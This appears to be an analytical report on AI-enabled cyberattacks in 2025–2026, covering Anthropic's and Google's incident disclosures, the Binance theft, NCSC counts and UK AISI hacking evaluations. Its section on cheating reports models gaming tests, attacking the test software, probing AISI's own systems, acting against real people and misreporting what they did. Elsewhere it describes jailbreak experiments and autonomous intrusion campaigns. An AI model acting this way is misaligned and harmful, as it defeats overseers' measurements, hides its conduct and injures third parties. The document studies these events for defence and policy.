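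Klein replied to the technical complaints by saying that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later repeated the main claims under oath, which makes a deliberate falsehood less likely but doesn't independently confirm them. Anthropic accepts Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new ones. The company claims that AI let the hackers use old methods faster and on more targets. As for Tentler's doubt, CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

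The link to China is harder to assess because, according to Klein, some of the evidence had to stay secret. The evidence Anthropic has made public includes overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest Chinese intelligence, and a working day from nine to six with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the US of using the issue to smear China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suspected that they wanted the publicity. Graham said they chose Claude because it was better than what they had at home. Who ran the campaign matters for estimating how much harm AI added, since a government with plenty of trained hackers could have done more of this without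 AI than a small gang could.

No victim or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists it in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks, but the entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, draws on Anthropic's account and adds no evidence.

There is better evidence that other hackers were using AI in similar ways. A month before Anthropic's announcement, the security company Volexity published technical evidence that a group with suspected links to China was using language models in its operations. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes other China-aligned groups that used AI to develop malware and improve an exploit.

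Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. It is easier to check than the company's earlier reporting because this time Anthropic included indicators of compromise, a change Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. One case was a Russia-linked campaign against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations. A Microsoft investigation had linked part of that activity to a known Russian espionage group. In another case, criminals collected access tokens (digital keys) for more than 40 corporate cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, according to Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

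These cases make the account of GTG-1002 more believable, but they don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and gave no overall figures for misuse.

### Harm and monitoring

If Anthropic's account is broadly right, spies can have a model do most of the work in a real operation and still steal data. That is better evidence that harm will rise than that it has already risen. Anthropic gave no estimate of the damage, and the experts who played down the threat between its August and November reports were not clearly wrong. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI noted that NotPetya, perhaps the costliest cyberattack ever, did about $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. Schneier described the results of telling an AI to break into a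 network as not zero, but not great. The campaign's four successes in about 30 attempts, with people supervising, fit that description fairly well.

The case is stronger evidence for monitoring. Refusals failed in this campaign for the reason Kapoor and Narayanan give, but the hackers' sustained activity still exposed them. Lee argues that the developer can also see the early stages of an attack, which the target's security staff can't. This is partly an overstatement, because scanning a network sends traffic that the target could detect, but the target can't see an attacker writing an exploit.

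It's hard to know how much harm the monitoring prevented. Most of the intrusions failed, and Anthropic hasn't explained how much this was due to the account bans, the model's mistakes or the targets' own defences. Anthropic also found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, which could keep using it after the bans. Anthropic's warning probably helped organisations in that position more than the bans did.

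Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect this group because the hackers had to use the company's systems, which attackers with a capable open-weight model don't have to do. Even when a company catches attackers, the public may hear of it only if the company chooses to publish its findings. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned after the September 2026 report that companies will stop publishing unless someone gives them a reason to continue or requires it.

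## Attacks run without a human operator in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) reported that Russian-speaking attackers had run a system that went from a newly published patch to an intrusion without human intervention. In the GTG-1002 campaign a year earlier, people had made perhaps four to six decisions per operation.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that victim data on a server the attackers used pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google named no group or state. It calls the attackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian. This is fairly thin evidence, since anyone can write comments in Russian and the person running a program may not have written it. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information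 Age, 2026) says only that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

"No human in the loop" describes only the intrusions. Somebody still built the system, paid for the models behind it and, it seems, preferred French targets. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, called it the first example "that we identified" of attackers automating everything from finding a flaw to getting into an organisation. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to get from a published fix to an "attempted break-in". The difference between attempted and successful break-ins matters for estimating harm, but Otto's account doesn't say how many of the French sites the attackers got into or what the owners lost.

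Google's analysts found that such tools are fast but leave many traces for defenders to find. That makes them poorly suited to spies who want to stay hidden in a network for months, and Costello thinks well-resourced states keep their advantage in long, targeted operations. Criminals who want to steal something and leave have less reason to avoid detection. The traces also help only defenders who look for them, and a small school may have nobody reading its website's logs.

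### What speed changes

Faster exploitation mostly hurts organisations that already patch quickly. Suppose attackers used to need four days after a patch came out to exploit the flaw, and now need one. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's data, is then exposed for 42 days instead of 39. One that takes seven days is exposed for six days instead of three, which is twice as long. For slower organisations, the bigger danger may be that automation makes it worthwhile to attack flaws that no skilled person would have bothered with.

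Exploits written quickly don't always work, though. On 21 October 2026, developers released patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, but most of them didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Claude had also falsely claimed success during the GTG-1002 campaign. Counting published exploits would have badly overstated the threat, but one working exploit is enough to do damage, and defenders lose time separating it from those that don't work.

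### Why a rise in exploited flaws doesn't prove that AI caused it

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If exploited zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But they are not independent, since one group can use several in a single campaign, and one unusually high month does not yet establish a trend.

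Even a lasting rise in zero-days could have several causes. Defenders may be noticing more of them, or the number may be growing because of a new conflict or because a government has hired more hackers. A zero-day also doesn't show whether a person or a model found it.

A wider count, which also includes flaws that had a patch when attackers used them, has the same problem. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, Google's study of 30 September, Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee found 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds. They attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting serious known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which is a little hard to reconcile with the 22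 zero-days in August.

Over the same eight months, the number of new flaws disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. With more flaws to choose from, attackers could exploit more of them without changing their methods. A few suppliers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures, so the total also depends on how thoroughly people examine those suppliers' products.

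AI can contribute to attacks even when the attackers don't use it. In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven. Greig's account doesn't establish whether any of the six used AI. If none did, AI still helped cause the intrusions through research meant to improve security, and an AI developer looking for malicious accounts would have found nothing wrong.

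Google's researchers say that AI is measurably changing how quickly flaws are found and exploited. They call it only "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for known flaws than for new ones. The French case is better evidence of how attackers use AI than any of these totals, because investigators found the attackers' system.

### How widespread such attacks are

People remained involved in the operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. That is closer to GTG-1002 than to the French case. Anthropic says this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims that, in Anthropic's judgement,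 would have required many skilled people a year earlier. None of the cyberattacks involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

"Most" here means most of the notable cases Anthropic chose to describe. The company defines uplift more ambitiously than usual, as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Speed is the easiest of these to document. In one break-in, criminals went from a single stolen digital key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The extra harm is harder to judge, because Anthropic suspects that these criminals belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that has carried out several large data thefts, and some of their victims would presumably have lost data even without AI.

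Anthropic's data probably understate the problem because the most capable attackers may avoid its models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. In a separate analysis, Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and found that the catalogue had no entry for an attack that AI carries out without human intervention. Security teams that record incidents with ATT&CK therefore have no standard way to note that an attack ran without a human operator.

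According to press reports from October, one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks, starting on 25 September. They succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The AI models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful breach, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. That figure excludes the time the hacker spent setting up the agents.

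Unlike the French case, this one includes two of the three quantities needed to estimate harm: about 1,200 attempts and a success rate of roughly 8%. The damage per success is missing, and could range from a nuisance to the loss of a company's customer records. The success rate is lower than GTG-1002's (four successes in about 30 attempts), but at around $4 an attempt, a hacker can afford many failures.

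According to Forlini, the hacker had nothing more to do after sending the agents off. This was more than seven weeks before Google announced its "first", so the word is best read as Vanderlee used it, to mean the first example Google had identified. Google's claim also includes automating the search for the flaw, which may be what was new. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no human attacker behind them, but that incident was not misuse.

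Two other campaigns hit many victims. In August, attackers who used language models for much of the work targeted hundreds of organisations that run PaperCut, an Australian print-management program. In October, an autonomous model attacked the coding platform OpenCode for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into some users' accounts and spent their money. The breach affected 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

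Jessica Ji, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, says autonomous attacks are becoming more common, mainly because models have become better at analysing code and using other software. The cases support this, at least to the extent that several unrelated attackers now work this way, but they don't show how often such attacks happen. Only attacks that leave traces come to light, so a quieter system could have been running for months without being reported.

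### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, more than half of what NotPetya is thought to have cost worldwide. Binance says the hackers used sham job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools, according to Cabral (2026), *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. They also tampered with a developer tool and spent months working their way in, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026).

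The AI tool involved in the theft belonged to the victim. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the theft looks more like the danger Marcus and Hamiel warned of, in which AI gives attackers a weak point to exploit, than like the attacks on the French websites.

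The Binance incident probably counts as an AI-enabled attack if the term covers any attack in which an AI system did something useful for the attacker, but probably not if the attackers have to bring their own AI. Including it would add $6.3 billion to the total losses from AI-enabled attacks in 2026. The known losses at OpenCode are negligible by comparison.

A more useful test is whether the theft would have succeeded without the AI tool. To apply it, an investigator would have to work out what the hackers could have done with, say, an ordinary administrator's account. Segal's claim that the other steps needed no AI doesn't answer this, nor does it establish that the hackers did those steps without AI. The FBI blames North Korea, and Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use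 AI to research targets and deceive people. Both uses would help somebody stage a fake job interview. But this belief concerns North Korean hackers in general, so it is weak evidence about this theft.

Refusals and account bans work against outsiders who misuse a developer's model. If attackers hijack a company's internal tool, the company probably gains more from limiting the tool to the access it needs (least privilege).

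AI also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for an attack. Investigators used to treat skilled work as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable because individuals can now run elaborate operations. A sophisticated attack doesn't prove that the attackers used AI, either. People can also suspect an attack when none has been established. After a run of technology outages in November, Gil Messing of the security company Check Point questioned the official explanations and predicted that evidence of malicious intent would emerge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Until such evidence emerges, the outages can't be counted as attacks, whether by AI or by people.

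### The British incident count

Another approach is to count seriously harmful incidents, whatever their cause, and see whether the total changes as AI improves. Britain's NCSC recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*. Comms Council UK's *NCSC publish Annual Review 2025* (2025) describes these as incidents with major effects on government services, essential infrastructure, the wider economy or a large share of the population.

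That jump came too early to be the effect of autonomous AI attacks. The year in question ended before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign and more than a year before Google's report. Attackers who used AI as an assistant may have contributed, but the count doesn't separate their attacks from others. Calls to the NCSC for support stayed level while significant incidents doubled, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. So either the average incident became more serious, or the agency began rating similar incidents as more serious.

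In spring 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said there were about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. That is the same rate as 204 a year. If his figure was up to date, a period of rapid progress in AI had not yet changed the total.

In the 12 months to May 2026, the NCSC separately counted more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. These figures do not show how the attacks worked.

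Totals like these are better for ruling out a large effect than for confirming one. If AI had already multiplied serious attacks tenfold, the British figure would almost certainly have risen well above four a week, unless defences had improved by a similar amount. But a rise could also come from war, crime or a change in how officials rate incidents. The count would also miss much of what autonomous agents have done so far. A break-in at a French entertainment site, or even a few hundred of them, would probably not meet the British definition of nationally significant.

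In November 2026 Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws. Google's figures are compatible with this, since disclosures doubled while exploitation grew more slowly. The NCSC says AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" and blames years of neglected maintenance.

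If the rise comes, incidents will often depend on both the owner's neglect and the attacker's AI. When an attacker's agent gets in through a flaw that the owner left unpatched for six weeks, an earlier patch would have prevented the intrusion, and a safeguard that stopped the agent might have too. There is no correct way to divide the damage between the two causes, but a government deciding what to fund doesn't need one. It can compare how many such intrusions each remedy would prevent for the same money.

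## How the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability

Counts of real incidents reflect war, crime and neglect as well as AI. Tests avoid this problem because researchers can give several models the same target and see how far each one gets. The most detailed public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. In its cyber tests, AISI normally switches off the developer's misuse filters to measure the most a model can do, rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

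AISI uses short tasks to test single skills and simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a longer attack.

### Tasks with a hidden flag

The short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that hacking competitions also use. The model gets a small, self-contained system with a weakness and has to exploit that weakness to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Some tasks involve attacking a website or breaking badly used cryptography. Others involve reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. A computer can check whether the model found the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer.

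AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require about one to three years of experience in security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The full suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Only eight of those 70 are expert tasks, so a single task can change a model's expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points.

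In early 2024, the models AISI tested completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the figure was 50%. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations.

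OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) quotes AISI's figures from 30 April as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 percentage points between the models, so GPT-5.5's higher score is weak evidence that it is better at hacking.

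Shanghai AI Laboratory divides its tests in a similar way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses capture-the-flag challenges to gauge uplift and longer simulated attacks to gauge autonomy. The challenges measure uplift only indirectly, because no person takes part in them. In tests that ended in January 2026, models solved easier challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. AISI's results in April made that finding out of date.

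### From one weak network to a hardened one

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which researchers can test attacks safely. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

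Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. This failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers.

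A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished both ranges. AISI then built harder ranges and reported on the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | What it simulates | Models that have completed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview (3 of 10 attempts; newer version 6 of 10), GPT-5.5 (3 of 10) |
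| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview (3 of 10) |
| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security controls | GPT-6 Astra (all 11 completed runs), GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12) |

If a model gets one try at each of the 32 steps and the steps are independent, a 90% success rate per step means it completes all 32 in about 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% per step it completes them in about 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% in about 60%. So a model can go from almost never finishing to finishing often without a dramatic change in any one skill.

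Ten attempts are also too few for precise comparisons. A model with a 45% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy has no planted attack route. The designers of The Last Ones put in a series of weaknesses that led to full control, so every model that tried it faced a problem with a known solution. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to take control of the research part of its network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

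Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 are more informative than 3 out of 10, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

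Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected models to take much longer to beat the range. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. The NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes how they should weigh their risks.

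### How AISI calculates a time horizon

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are a poor way to track progress over several years. A rise from 10% to 50% on apprentice tasks and the first success on an expert task are both improvements, but they have no common unit. AISI therefore also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long a human expert would take. The calculation, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out, has four steps:

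1. AISI assigns each short task a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
2. It runs the model on every task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how much work the model can do.
3. It uses the results to estimate how the model's success rate changes with task length, and finds the length at which the rate is 80%.
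4. It repeats this for the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The curve gives a doubling time.

AISI took the method from METR, a research non-profit that tracks how long a software task AI can complete. METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

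Here $t$ is the time an expert would need, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply its success rate falls. Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 gives $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $t = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. As long as $\beta$ stays about the same from one model to the next, the two horizons double at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI got the same doubling time for both.

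AISI's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The 16 minutes refers to the experts' time, not how long the model works. A model may struggle with a task that takes an expert five minutes and easily complete one that takes an afternoon.

### Two trends, and the models that beat both

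In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it looked only at the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer, and got 4.7 months. If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}.$$

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or about 2.8, in a year, so a model family that started at 16 minutes would reach about 45. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the factor is $2^{12/4.7}$, or about 5.9, and the same family would reach about 94 minutes. After two years, the horizon would be a little over two hours on the slower trend and about nine hours on the faster one.

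The faster estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year. AISI also analysed METR's figures for software tasks and found a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, but the two overlap, so this is some evidence that the trend isn't specific to AISI's tasks.

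Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. Over eight months, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow to 32 minutes on the slower trend and 52 on the faster. In May 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the last one every time once AISI lifted the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest hacking model at the time, so a fair comparison would start somewhat above 16 minutes, though probably not high enough to explain the difference.

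AISI didn't say whether the two models marked a single jump or the start of a faster trend. It had no good way to tell, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. To estimate $h$ and $\beta$ in the formula for $p(t)$, researchers need tasks that the model often fails. If it solves nearly everything up to 12 hours, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 fit the results about equally well. Six long tasks, few with human timings, would be a weak basis for an estimate even if the models had failed some of them.

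This limits the evidence for the second premise of the cyber argument. AISI can measure the rise in ability well while models are still failing its tests, but least well for the most capable models, which are the ones governments most want to know about. Zero Energy was a response to that problem, but models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it.

### What the token cap hides

AISI keeps the token cap low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But an attacker has no reason to stay under it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap, at a cost most criminal groups could easily afford. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its tests on The Last Ones, and thinks Mythos Preview would have done even better with more.

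The 2.5-million-token cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. In a separate study of budgets, AISI found that raising the caps changes both how capable models appear and how fast frontier models seem to improve. Reports of a doubling time should therefore include the cap.

AISI also connects the models it tests to tools through a fairly simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run programs and see the results. A better scaffold or a skilled person steering the model when it got stuck could raise the scores. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI didn't measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker.

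### Why a range is easier than a real network

Other features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, so a model faces no penalty for doing something that would set off an alarm in a real company. Google's analysts found that automated attack tools leave plenty of traces, so a good security team could make a big difference. The attacker also starts inside the network, which skips most of the work of getting in.

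Zero Energy removed only some of these advantages. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alert. One of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer computers before they could reach protected parts of the network, but a configuration mistake let them skip that step. These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed every time against a comparable company with a competent security team.

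They are weaker reasons to doubt that it would succeed against most companies. Zero Energy follows many good security practices, and it has no forgotten old systems and no employees to trick. Real networks usually have both, and each gives an attacker more ways in. When AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range in mid-November, its software was missing updates issued since September, but most organisations are also slow to install updates. On the other hand, most organisations use cloud services for logins and security, which the range lacks, so success on the range may not carry over.

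None of AISI's published ranges yet includes a defender who tries to stop the attack. AISI said in April that it wanted to add active monitoring and real-time response. Until it does, its results are a reasonable guide to attacks on organisations that don't monitor their networks, but a poor guide to attacks on banks or intelligence agencies.

### Models that cheat, and agents that leave the test

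A model can also find the flag without the skill the task is meant to test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI reported that every model it examined had sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that ran the test, though nobody had told them to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models didn't cheat more often.

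Unnoticed cheating would have inflated the scores. AISI reads the records of its tests by hand and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published results. This review gives less assurance about subtle cheating than about crude cheating, because reviewers could miss it. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they often failed to admit what they had done or described it as allowed.

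In one of these attempts, AISI had misconfigured the task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage. In August AISI disclosed a more serious incident in which, in a small number of runs, agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and with staff or software monitoring runs as they happen.

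AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. Tighter limits make the tests safer but less realistic, so the results may understate what an attacker's agent could do. The limits also make testing slower and more expensive at a time when developers release new models every few weeks.

### Do such tests credit the model with too much?

Riegler and colleagues, most of whom work at research institutes in Norway, think governments are relying on faulty measurements. They argue that common tests overstate harm and treat the abilities of the whole system, including its tools and instructions, as the model's own. They support each claim with an experiment.

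The experiment on harm tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A group of small open-weight models wrote 225 jailbreak attempts against each of two older commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attempts asked for a phishing email, instructions for making explosives or help breaking into a computer. Another AI model judged the answers and rated 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful.

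One of the researchers read every answer that the judge had counted as a success and found that many were neatly organised refusals. Attempts on GPT-4o produced harmful content that somebody could act on 45.8% of the time, while attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

The zero is less reliable than it looks. Only one person did the checking, and Riegler and colleagues kept no record of the individual decisions. They also had two automated graders score every answer against a published standard. The graders put Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.9% and 11.6%, and GPT-4o at 42.7% and 44.0%. The large gap between the two models remained, and most of it had not shown up in the original judge's scores.

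This is a good argument against letting an AI judge decide whether a safeguard has failed, but AISI scores hacking by whether a model finds the flag or takes over the network. The experiment also measured how well refusals hold up, while AISI switches off the developers' filters to see what models can do without them. The closest equivalent to a false success in AISI's tests is cheating that goes unnoticed, and its staff check for it. The more general warning that a high score isn't the same as harm still applies.

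### The experiment on small models with good tools

To test the claim about credit, Riegler and colleagues wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate vulnerabilities. They then built a bug-finding system around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The complete system, which included conventional bug-finding tools and material they had prepared by hand, found all nine. When they removed the hand-prepared material, the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

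Crediting the model with the score of nine out of nine would be badly wrong. The perfect score was also close to guaranteed, because the researchers had revised the system five times against the same nine flaws. They accept this and base their argument on the gap between nine and zero. That gap shows that a scaffold can account for nearly all of a system's success when the model is very weak, but not how much each contributes when the model is strong, because the researchers never varied the model's size. They say they don't claim that systems matter more than models.

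AISI's results help separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools. On The Last Ones, average progress differs widely between models given the same token budget. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successors succeeded every time. Unless AISI gave the newer models much better tools, which nothing in its account suggests, most of the difference comes from the models.

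Stronger evidence for Riegler and colleagues' view comes from another group's work on a system called AgentFlow. On a set of 89 computer tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. AISI also found that, in late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40%, though the advantage seemed to be shrinking by the end of 2025.

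But this evidence counts against the claim that tests exaggerate. AISI uses a simple scaffold. If a better one can multiply a model's success rate, AISI's scores are more likely to understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve than to overstate it. Riegler and colleagues similarly call developers' own tests a lower bound, because someone else may find a better way to draw out a model's abilities. The danger with AISI's scores is that a minister or company director will treat them as the most a model can do.

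Attacks in autumn 2026 support the view that the whole system matters. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI since September. The agency attributes the greater speed and lower cost of these attacks largely to ready-made attack software that people can combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers did not exploit new kinds of weakness, and the tools did not give them abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

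So attackers did not need GPT-6.2 Astra to cause the rise that the NCSC describes. AISI's headline results are for the best models in a plain scaffold, while many of these attackers seem to have used weaker models in purpose-built attack software. Riegler and colleagues recommend that testers report the model's contribution separately from that of the rest of the system. AISI could do this by testing a frontier model and an open one on the same range, each with AISI's usual scaffold and with the attack software that criminals already use. The comparison would also indicate how much withholding a developer's best model protects defenders, and how much attackers can make up for a weaker model with better tools.

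## Estimating harm from test scores

AISI's tests show that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a simulated company network, typically for about $168. Estimating how much money real companies will lose because the model exists also requires knowing how many criminals use it, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much each successful attack costs the victim.

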